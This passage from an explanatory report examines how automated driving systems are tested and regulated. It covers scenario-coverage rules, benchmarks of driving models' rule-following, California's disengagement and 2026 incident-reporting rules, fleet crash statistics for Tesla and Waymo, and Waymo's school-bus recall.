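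As Foretellix quotes them, the clauses require the manufacturer to describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios. The methods must draw on data, expert knowledge and random variation, and must cover normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The manufacturer must also explain how the scenarios it selects give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state its method, metrics and targets. The authority then assesses the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. An annex allows manufacturers to measure coverage by both the scenarios they put into testing and the driving abilities the vehicle demonstrates.

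None of the quoted clauses sets a number. A manufacturer could propose all 720 pairs as its target, and the authority would have to decide whether that was reasonable. Foretellix also concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. That goes further than the clauses it quotes, which include real-world testing among the sources of coverage.

The annex may matter most for inferred rules. Since the standard ODD vocabulary leaves out who may override a traffic light, a manufacturer could cover the whole ODD without testing how the vehicle responds to the worker's wave. A list of driving abilities could include "responds correctly to people directing traffic", and covering that ability would require tests with flags, paddles and hand signals.

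### How well driving models follow traffic rules

Several controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 measured rule-following or behaviour at roadworks. Ma and colleagues turned their scenes into multiple-choice questions about perception, prediction, planning and local rules, without naming the country. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compared driving on familiar simulated routes with driving on altered versions of them. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on planning paths through recorded roadworks.

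| Test | Systems | Number of scenarios | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrafficSignBench* | 8 standard planners | 5,800 | 91–97% |
| *TrafficSignBench* | 1 planner trained on sign-obeying examples | 5,800 | 28% |
| Ma and colleagues | 7 models without the local rule | 5,053 questions | 39–58% |
| Ma and colleagues | 7 models with the local rule | 5,053 questions | 22–43% |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | 7 models on familiar routes | 100 | 15–64% |
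| Gerstenecker and colleagues | 7 models on altered routes | 100 | 39–72% |
| Liao and colleagues | 6 models at roadworks | about 1,170 | 70–82% |

Each test defines failure differently, so their failure rates are not comparable. *TrafficSignBench* scores obedience and arrival together. Its standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, which explains much of their poor result. The specially trained planner broke the rule in only 3.4% of scenes. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but then crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive. All the planners received sign data directly, so the test does not measure how well they read signs through a camera.

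A good general driving score was no guide to rule-following. Across nine planners, the correlation between the two was −0.20.

Liao and colleagues counted a plan as a failure if it strayed too far, in pixels, from the recorded path, and a scenario as a failure if more than half of its plans failed. A different but lawful path around the cones could therefore count as a failure. The six models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. The result is strong evidence that roadworks were hard for the models of 2025, but weaker evidence about current ones.

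The experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest to changing the rule while keeping the scene fixed. When they built the questions, they paired the same image with other countries' rules to check that the answer depended on local law. For example, a right turn on red is generally prohibited in Japan but often allowed in the United States. Without the rule in its prompt, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. Adding the Japanese rule raised its score for Japan to 82.4%, so it had apparently seen the relevant signs but had not known what they meant.

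Accuracy fell noticeably when the models were given a rule that did not match the scene. This is partly encouraging for a system such as LLaDA, which is supposed to follow the text it retrieves, but it also means that a car that retrieved the wrong country's handbook might follow it without detecting the mismatch. A separate method trained two models on the rules of all six countries, so that they no longer needed the text. It raised one model's accuracy from 57.9% to 75.7% and made it less sensitive to wrong rules. A model trained this way may also respond less to a corrected handbook, and the authority could no longer read the rule in a separate document.

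Removing the image shows how much of the score came from looking at the scene.

| Model | Rule and image | Rule without image | Image without rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 72.2% | 66.4% | 60.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.2% | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.8% |

All three models answered more questions correctly with the rule alone than with the image alone. Ma and colleagues attribute part of this to cautious guesses, such as slowing down or yielding, which are often right regardless of the scene. Answering a question is also easier than driving, so for some questions in their own test, Chembu and colleagues supply a reference path for the changed situation. Testers can then check whether the model's path changes along with its answer.

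### Scenes that a tester treats as equal

All coverage measures rest on an assumption. Let *d*(*s*) be the tester's description of scene *s*, such as "red light, red flag, daylight". If two scenes *s* and *t* have the same description, the tester runs one and assumes that the result holds for the other:

if *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), the car follows the same rule in *s* and *t*

If most workers in a model's training recordings wore yellow, the model may have learned to obey people in yellow jackets. An engineer can check for a rule like this in hand-written rules but not in a learned model's parameters.

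Suppose the tester's actor also wears yellow and the car passes all 50 red-flag runs. If 40% of real workers wear orange and the model ignores them, the car fails in 40% of the situations that the coverage report marks as tested. Adding jacket colour to the list would fix this gap but would not cover the next feature nobody considered, such as a van parked behind the worker.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found rules of this kind in simulation. A tester would probably describe roadworks with and without a warning sign in the same words, since the blocked lane is what matters. When the researchers removed the sign, the model TransFuser++ dropped from 33 points to 0 on a 100-point scale that combines driving quality and success. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, dropped from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left only the large warning sign.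 It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones instead of for an obstacle. It also swerved around roadworks beside its lane that did not block it.

A similar shortcut appeared in a right-of-way scenario. In the familiar version, an emergency vehicle takes the test car's right of way. When an ordinary car took it instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions. Both seem to have inferred that only emergency vehicles do this. Each of these findings rests on a few routes, because the 100 pairs cover 17 classes of scenario, and the simulator is only moderately realistic. Still, they show that a model can pass a scenario for a reason its testers would reject.

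### Paired tests

A paired test looks for such reasons directly. The tester runs a scene twice and changes one feature. If the feature matters in law, the car's response should change. If it doesn't, the response should stay the same. For the worker with the red flag, the pairs could include these:

| Change to the scene | Correct response | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The worker waves with an empty hand | Changes to waiting | The car obeys any arm movement |
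| The worker faces a colleague and waves to them | Changes to waiting | The car ignores whom the signal is for |
| The worker wears orange instead of yellow | Still proceeds | The car relies on the jacket |
| A van stands behind the worker | Still proceeds | The car relies on the background |

Scenarios can be tested in pairs that differ in only one feature. A car that always waits or always proceeds would fail some of these tests, so general caution is not enough to pass. Testing pairs also takes fewer runs than testing every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations but need only 20 pairs per starting scene, although this misses failures that require two changes at once.

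*TrafficSignBench* ran an experiment of this type, testing the specially trained planner on 580 scenes and then again with each sign reduced to an anonymous object. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, which is good evidence that the planner was responding to the signs. At pedestrian crossings, compliance stayed at 100%, but the road markings and pedestrians were still there, so the planner may be relying on those cues. To find out, a tester would next have to remove the markings and keep the sign.

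Paired tests need a control to check that the altered routes are still drivable. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a hand-written driving program, which had full information, on every route. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were still drivable. If a model samples its output at random, testers should also run it several times on each scene, because chance could otherwise look like an effect of the change. Testers should also inspect the failures to find their cause. When stickers or snow partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but was penalised for stopping too far from the line.

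Paired tests are limited because a person still chooses which features to change. For example, they can reveal whether the car relies on someone's jacket only if a tester already suspects that it might.

### Hidden and randomised tests

A hidden test set also guards against developers training on the test. Gerstenecker and colleagues complain that the usual benchmarks for their simulator reuse scenarios from training, so a model can succeed by memorising them. *LaWanle* gives an idea of how much targeted training can raise a score. A lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator passed 51% after training on recorded drives, and 76% after further training in the simulator itself. The simulator training may have improved the model's driving in general, but a test in the same simulator cannot separate that from familiarity with the simulator.

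The UN rules let authorities use unfamiliar scenarios. Under a proposed explanation of the draft regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor selects scenarios for confirmatory tests, which may lie inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. The assessor may base the selection on the manufacturer's system description, safety concept and safety claims. That is sensible for checking the claims, but an assessor who works only from those documents will probably overlook the same features as the manufacturer. Road workers and traffic police could suggest scenarios that neither would think of. The authority would also have to replace scenarios after use, because a manufacturer that learns why its car failed can train it for that scenario.

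Of the three methods, only randomised testing can find a feature nobody suspected, and only if the random variation includes that feature. A simulator varies only the features that have a setting, so if jacket colour has none, a million random runs will all use the same colour. Randomly chosen recordings of real roadworks contain the actual mix of jackets, vans and gestures, including any that nobody listed. If a feature always misleads the car and occurs in 1% of scenes, a random sample of 300 scenes has a 95% chance of including it.

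An authority could combine the methods by drawing scenes of real roadworks at random from recordings the manufacturer has never had, asking someone who knows the local law to decide the correct response, and editing each scene into pairs to find out what the car relies on. A model that chose the wrong rule one time in five, the rate assumed in the earlier risk calculation, would almost certainly fail within the first 20 or 30 scenes. A model that did so once in 10,000 would probably pass all 300. Supporting a limit that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 scenes without a failure, and a person would have to decide the correct response for each one.

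## Disengagement reports and what is replacing them

Companies that test automated cars on public roads already employ people to judge a car's behaviour scene by scene. A test driver behind the wheel watches the road and takes over when the car fails or seems about to do something dangerous. This switch from automated to manual driving is called a disengagement. California required companies to report disengagements for about ten years, until new rules replaced the reports in April 2026.

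### What California counted

Section 227.50 of California's regulations required companies with a testing permit to send an annual disengagement report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Seven manufacturers had to file the first reports by 1 January 2016, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Google's report covered cases where the software detected a failure and handed control to the driver, and cases where the driver took over for safety reasons.

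Google's cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads and disengaged 341 times. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, notes that 272 of these disengagements were technology failures, ranging from broken wires to odd sensor readings. Drivers initiated the other 69. In 13 cases, fewer than 4% of all disengagements, the driver's takeover kept the car from touching another object.

Dividing miles by disengagements gives one number per company, which news outlets used as a score. CDRinfo's *Latest DMV Report Shows Self-driving Cars May Still Need a Driver* (2018) reported this number for Waymo, Google's former self-driving unit, and called it a failure rate. The table adds Google's first report and an early one from the supplier Delphi, whose figures come from Consumer Watchdog.

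| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 18 |
| Google, first report | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Waymo, report published in 2018 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |

By this measure, Waymo's cars were about 300 times better than Delphi's. Automated driving in California later grew to 9.1 million miles in 2023, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025). In 2025, 31 companies were testing with safety drivers, six were testing without them and three were running services.

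### Why a cautious company scores worse

The score combines two quantities. Let *s* be the number of doubtful situations a car gets into per mile, and *p* the share of them in which the driver steps in. Then:

miles per disengagement = 1 / (*s* × *p*)

The software and the route determine *s*, while the driver's instructions and temperament determine *p*. A company can double its score by halving either one. Halving *s* is progress if the route stays the same, but halving *p* only means that the company's drivers intervene less.

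Suppose two companies run identical software on the same roads. Each drives 100,000 miles and meets 100 doubtful situations, ten of which would end in a collision if nobody intervened.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to drivers | Take over whenever in doubt | Take over only if a crash looks likely |
| Takeovers | 50 | 10 |
| Collisions prevented | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |

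Company B scores five times better than company A, although it has two collisions and company A has none.

The reports show how much both driving difficulty and the threshold for disengaging could vary. Google's first cars drove mainly in the suburbs around Mountain View, whereas Delphi reported disengaging for construction zones, emergency vehicles and lane changes in heavy traffic. Google also said that it was not trying to minimise disengagements and that it encouraged handovers so that its engineers could learn from them. An expert quoted by Consumer Watchdog asked how bad an outcome a takeover had to prevent before a company such as Waymo would count it.

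Publishing the score could also affect safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, argued that disengagements had no standard meaning and that reporting them could discourage safety drivers from stepping in. Its objection appears in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules and answers public comments. The companies it represents had an interest in fewer reports, but the example above shows the same incentive.

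The score also gives no information about a car with no driver to take over. Companies running a commercial service did not have to file the reports, as San Francisco's municipal transportation agency noted when it welcomed a plan to include those companies (SFMTA, 2024). Automated trips rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, by SFCTA's count, so the reports probably covered a shrinking share of automated driving.

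### What the descriptions were worth

Companies also had to give a reason for each disengagement, and these reasons may have been more useful than the totals. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used AI language models to sort disengagement reports by cause. No category made up more than 24% of the reports with a known cause. Planning accounted for 21%, perception and general system problems for 17% each, control for 11%, and errors in estimating the car's position for 9%. Only 1% had causes outside the automated driving system.

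The five most common specific causes were wrong predictions of what other road users would do, inaccurate object detection, motion-planning problems, differences between the map and the road, and hardware problems. The list has no separate category for wrongly inferred rules. If a car drove through a red light after a courtesy wave, an analyst could file it under motion planning or wrong predictions. The percentages therefore do not show how often drivers intervened because the car had inferred the wrong rule.

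Individual descriptions could still help with hazard analysis. Delphi reported that its cars sometimes could not read traffic signals in poor sun, which is a triggering condition under the SOTIF standard. An engineer at another company could add it to a hazard list without knowing how cautious Delphi's drivers were. Consumer Watchdog defended the reports as the only way for the public to learn what happened during tests on public roads.

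### The categories adopted in 2026

California first planned to expand disengagement reporting. A 2024 draft would have required monthly reports, and the formal proposal of April 2025 still contained a section on them. The DMV removed that section in December 2025 after companies objected. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says the department wanted to avoid excessive reporting of routine deactivations and focus on events relevant to safety. The final statement says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

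The final statement also says the former rule covered any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the two kinds of event in Google's first report. If the department and the companies understood the rule differently, the totals were even less comparable than they appeared.

The new rules were approved on 28 April 2026, and their text is in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. In the rules, "dynamic driving task" means the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres. Test vehicles now generate three main kinds of report besides crash reports and mileage.

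| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction in the automated driving system or another vehicle system prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving task on a sustained basis, and a test driver takes over in response |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane on a public road, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver, on the spot or remote |
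| Hard braking | The automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and sheds at least 3 m/s, on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more |

Companies must report braking only when it meets both the deceleration and speed-loss thresholds. A car that brakes at 5.5 m/s² for half a second loses 2.75 m/s, so the company does not have to report it. At 6 m/s², the car loses 3 m/s in the same time, and the company must report the event.

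Companies testing vehicles have had to file these reports and monthly mileage totals since 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect on 28 April. Companies running a commercial service instead file quarterly reports, covering immobilisations for driverless vehicles and system failures for cars that still need a person ready to take over. Their first report is due after the first full calendar quarter under the new rules, July to September 2026.

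The new reports are more precise than the old ones. For an immobilisation, the company must state how long the vehicle stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. For hard braking, it gives the type of object the system perceived, the distance to it and the closing speed. These fields are easier to compare across companies than a driver's reason for taking over.

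### When the system works but the rule is wrong

A confident mistake about a rule may not fit any of the new categories. Suppose a test car at the roadworks treats a courtesy wave as permission to pass the red light. Its cameras, computer and brakes all work, and the model's output shows no uncertainty. The test driver brakes when the car moves off. The former rule counted this as a disengagement for safety, whatever the cause. Under the new rule, the company must first decide whether the misreading was a malfunction.

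The adopted text gives some support to a broad reading, since its system failures include situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". The causes a company can select include construction and other road users' actions, as well as hardware and software problems. A car that regularly misreads hand signals arguably does not perform the driving task reliably.

Other parts of the record favour a narrow reading. The definition begins with the word "malfunction", and the same regulation lists functional safety and the safety of the intended function as separate subjects. That follows the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, under which the misread wave would not be a malfunction. The DMV also explains that a driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a system failure.

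Companies disputed the definition during the rulemaking. Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, called it vague and feared that it might recreate or expand disengagement reporting. Waymo asked the DMV to limit it to failures that would probably end the trip at once if nobody intervened. The DMV refused because this would leave out conditions that require a fallback or remote support but don't immediately end the trip. Waymo's version would almost certainly have excluded the courtesy wave, since the car would have kept going. The adopted version doesn't settle whether the wave counts, so a company could omit it in good faith.

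The DMV defended the change as a move from subjective driver actions to objective events. But someone at the company still has to decide whether a malfunction prompted the takeover, which can be harder to judge than whether the driver acted for safety. The judgment is particularly hard with an end-to-end model. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group on automated driving that such systems make root-cause analysis difficult, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary.

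The table compares how the former and new rules would treat several events at the roadworks.

| Event | Former disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A camera fails and the test driver takes over | Counted | Counted as a system failure |
| A test car starts to pass the red light on a courtesy wave and the driver stops it | Counted | Counted only if the company calls the misreading a malfunction |
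| A driverless car passes the red light on a courtesy wave through an empty junction | Not counted | Not counted |
| A driverless car does the same and brakes hard for cross traffic | Not counted | Counted if the posted limit is at least 35 mph |
| A driverless car ignores the worker's red flag and waits until a remote assistant advises it to go | Not counted unless the software detected a failure | Probably not counted |
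| A driverless car ignores the flag and waits until an employee drives it away | Not counted unless the software detected a failure | Counted as an immobilisation |

The new categories therefore record some driverless events that the former rule missed, but they may no longer record when a test driver catches the system using a wrong rule. SFMTA explained that these observations are valuable because a test driver can use their own senses to understand the road and nearby people when the system seems to be making an error.

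At the rates assumed in the earlier risk calculation, a car would meet 200 workers overriding a red light in a million kilometres of city driving and choose the wrong rule 40 times. If test drivers caught three-quarters of these errors, the former reporting requirement would have produced 30 reports, and the new one might produce none.

### Objections from San Francisco

Errors of this kind already occur on the road. In comments on the revised rules, SFMTA (2025) wrote that motorcycle police and traffic control officers trying to close a lane often see automated vehicles pull around them. Police escorting dignitaries signal with words, whistles, body language and arm movements. Some automated vehicles do not respond properly, so officers have resorted to stopping one motorcycle directly in front of each automated vehicle.

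The agency called the lane-closure incidents difficult to document, so their rate is unknown. A vehicle that drives around an officer has not stopped, and it may not brake or show any malfunction, so it could break the rule repeatedly without adding anything to the three new reports. An officer can record the violation in a separate notice of noncompliance, but only if they see it and have time to file the form.

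SFMTA also objected to the definition of an immobilisation, which uses the phrase "active travel lane". The phrase is not a term in California law, and the agency feared that companies would decide for themselves when a lane was active. It also warned that a vehicle could block a street for 10, 20 or 30 minutes while waiting for remote help, and that its operator might still consider it able to continue. The final text kept the phrase and set no time limit. The reporting form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving a stopped vehicle, which suggests that some of these waits should count as immobilisations, but the definition mentions only retrieval and human driving.

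The speed threshold for braking reports leaves another gap. SFMTA pointed out that most automated driving in California had been in San Francisco, which has hardly any roads with limits of 35 mph or more. The DMV chose the threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. That is reasonable for rear-end crashes, but gestures, crossings and temporary traffic orders are common on slow city streets.

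Even when a braking event must be reported, the report may not reveal that the car was following a wrong rule. An earlier draft required companies to describe everything that contributed to each event and what they had done about it, but the DMV dropped this requirement as too laborious. If a car goes through a red light because of a courtesy wave and brakes for a crossing van, the company will therefore report "another vehicle" and need not mention the wave. The department can request more information about an incident, including video, but a report that omits the wave may give it no reason to ask.

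The DMV could keep a narrower version of the old category. Companies would report takeovers in which the driver believed the car was about to break a traffic rule or disregard someone directing traffic. They would not have to decide whether anything had malfunctioned. Some drivers would still take over sooner than others, so nobody should rank companies by the totals. But the descriptions of the takeovers would show which signs, gestures and temporary orders the cars misread.

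### Leading indicators

In the rulemaking, Kodiak argued that the DMV should rely mainly on crash reports. The department replied that crash reports come only after harm has occurred and don't capture near misses or gradual declines in performance. Crashes are lagging indicators because they record outcomes, while leading indicators measure what tends to precede a crash, such as a very short following distance.

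Hard braking is meant to be a leading indicator, but it is ambiguous. Daimler Truck told the DMV that it often reflects safe driving. SFMTA supported the reports but agreed that sudden braking can be either an excellent response to a surprise or a failure to anticipate an obvious risk. A count of hard-braking events cannot distinguish the two, although the reported distance and closing speed may help.

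The European Commission presented a test of two other indicators to the UN working group in October 2026. The test, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings of people driving their own cars, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators were distance headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time-to-collision, which is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of four seconds.

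The Commission used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. The curve plots the share of crashes an indicator detects against the share of normal driving it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the indicator gives a randomly chosen crash a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

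For example, suppose three crashes have headways of 3, 6 and 12 m, and three normal drives have headways of 10, 25 and 40 m. There are nine ways to pair a crash with a normal drive. The crash has the shorter headway in every pair except 12 m against 10 m, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. In the Commission's test, distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision scored 0.832.

Both results are good, but they do not mean that 88% or 83% of alarms are correct. An indicator with an AUC of about 0.88 could have a threshold that catches 80% of crashes and flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 contains a crash, a million stretches contain 100. The indicator would catch 80 of them and also flag nearly 200,000 normal stretches, so only about one alarm in 2,500 would correspond to a crash. It is therefore better suited to tracking a fleet over time than to judging a single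 event. The gap is also always short just before a car hits the one in front, and the scores do not show how early the warning comes.

The drivers in these recordings were human, so the relationship between headway and crashes may differ for automated cars. The Commission plans to extend the work to other datasets and field data.

Neither indicator is designed to detect a wrong rule. If a car treats a courtesy wave as permission to pass a red light and nobody is ahead, it has unlimited headway and no time-to-collision. To measure such errors before they cause harm, a company could extend the random sampling suggested for scenario tests to its vehicles in service. It would log each time its cars detect a person directing traffic or standing beside the lane at roadworks, and have a random sample reviewed even if nobody braked or complained. The log would still omit anyone the cars failed to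 detect.

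## Crash rates and investigations of vehicles in service

For evidence from vehicles in service, authorities currently rely more on crash rates and investigations than on reviews of randomly sampled encounters, which would measure how often a fleet gets a rule wrong. Authorities use crash rates to compare a fleet's collisions with those of human drivers, and they investigate particular events to find the cause and prevent a repeat.

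### Miles without a failure

Many claims about a fleet start from a distance driven without some kind of failure. Assume that failures occur independently, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is:

P(no failure) = exp(−*λn*)

A fleet with a high failure rate can still have a clean record by luck. To limit that chance to 5%, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for the distance:

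*n* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

If the true rate were *λ* or higher, *n* miles with no events would occur at most 5% of the time, so such a record supports an upper limit of *λ* with 95% confidence. This formula gives the earlier figure of 3 million km for a limit of one event per million km.

RAND, an American research organisation, applied the method to road deaths in 2016. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, its researchers used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

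*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have used the rate of fatal crashes per mile instead of deaths per mile, since one crash can kill several people. In the figures it cites, 32,166 crashes caused 35,091 deaths. Counting crashes would raise the required distance by 9%, to about 300 million miles.

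The formula also assumes that no failures occur. If one does, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.74, and RAND's distance becomes 435 million miles.

### Supervised Teslas in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June 2026, reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km since the approval "without any relevant incidents". Solving the formula for the rate gives:

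*λ* = 3 / 24 million km = 1 per 8 million km

With 95% confidence, relevant incidents therefore happen no more than about once per 8 million km. This is weak evidence about deaths, because RAND's distance is 442 million km, about 18 times the distance driven. It could be reassuring about more common events, but only under several assumptions.

The upper limit on the incident rate depends on what counts as a relevant incident, which RDW does not define. The term could mean a fatal crash, any crash with an injury, or any event that led to an inquiry. If one event in those 24 million km qualified, the limit would rise to one per 5 million km. RDW also does not say whether the system was active for the whole distance. If it was active for only half, the limit would be one per 4 million km.

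The software also has to stay the same. If Tesla updated it during the period, the record mixes several versions.

Finally, the record covers a car and a human supervisor together. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise become incidents, the system could make such an error every 80,000 km and stay within the limit. Without a driver, all of those errors would become incidents.

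Human supervision also hides the system's errors about rules. At the rate assumed earlier, one worker overriding a red light per 5,000 km, the Dutch cars would have met 4,800 such workers. If the system had judged all of them correctly, its error rate would be at most about one in 1,600. But when the car misreads a wave and the driver brakes, there is probably no incident to record, so RDW's record cannot support that figure.

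### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no supervisor in the car can mask their errors by taking over. Waymo publishes a running comparison of the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

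| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, so it does not show whether the zero-failure formula applies.

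Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. If Waymo did this by dividing the rate by 0.68, its own injury crash rate would still be about 74% below the benchmark without the correction, compared with 82% with it.

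Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. The published figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The exact interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is 85% below 58.

Results for single cities can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes, a difference of −100% from the human rate. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore does not show that the cars have a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. In Los Angeles, zero serious crashes in 67.1 million miles give a limit of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

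Waymo also sorts the crashes by type. The table shows injury crashes regardless of fault and omits only a small group of other types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
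| Between vehicles, lateral (such as a sideswipe) | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The intersection figure is indirect evidence that the fleet usually obeys traffic rules, since drivers who run red lights or ignore right of way cause many intersection crashes. A fleet that often did either in busy traffic would probably have more than 15 of these crashes.

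The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car runs a red light and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out their crash. Police records count human drivers' crashes the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it misses some of the harm that breaking a rule can cause.

### Independent checks on the comparison

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and the methods come from its own safety publications. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can check much of the work because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo lists the report numbers.

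The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own study of reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", so the two have some connection, but the institute sorted the crashes itself.

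Sorting the crash reports took a lot of judgement. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while human drivers report only some of their crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and kept the 22% that met this test. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

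The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The Austin sample was small, so that figure may be due to chance. Waymo itself reports an 84% reduction in Austin, but it counts only injury crashes and includes later mileage.

IIHS's main criticism is of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for the others. The institute concludes that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

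### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

While Waymo's cars had better crash figures than human drivers, they were repeatedly breaking a simple, clearly signaled rule. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals (flashing red lights and a folding stop arm), and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road.

NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had approached a bus from a side street and stopped, then driven around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off.

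Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how cars that had stopped correctly for a school bus could drive on too early. Waymo had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus determined that they might be in its way, so they moved off.

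Expressed as rules, the car's behaviour ranked "do not hold up a bus" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Engineers had apparently designed the first as a feature, and the change in prediction made it apply in the wrong place. Waymo does not explain how much of this behaviour engineers wrote and how much a model learned, so the case is weak evidence about inferred rules.

Counts of the events differ by source. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and to no collisions. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports 20 incidents in the Austin school district alone by early January. Schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

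Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of a bus's way over staying stopped. The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining one from 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

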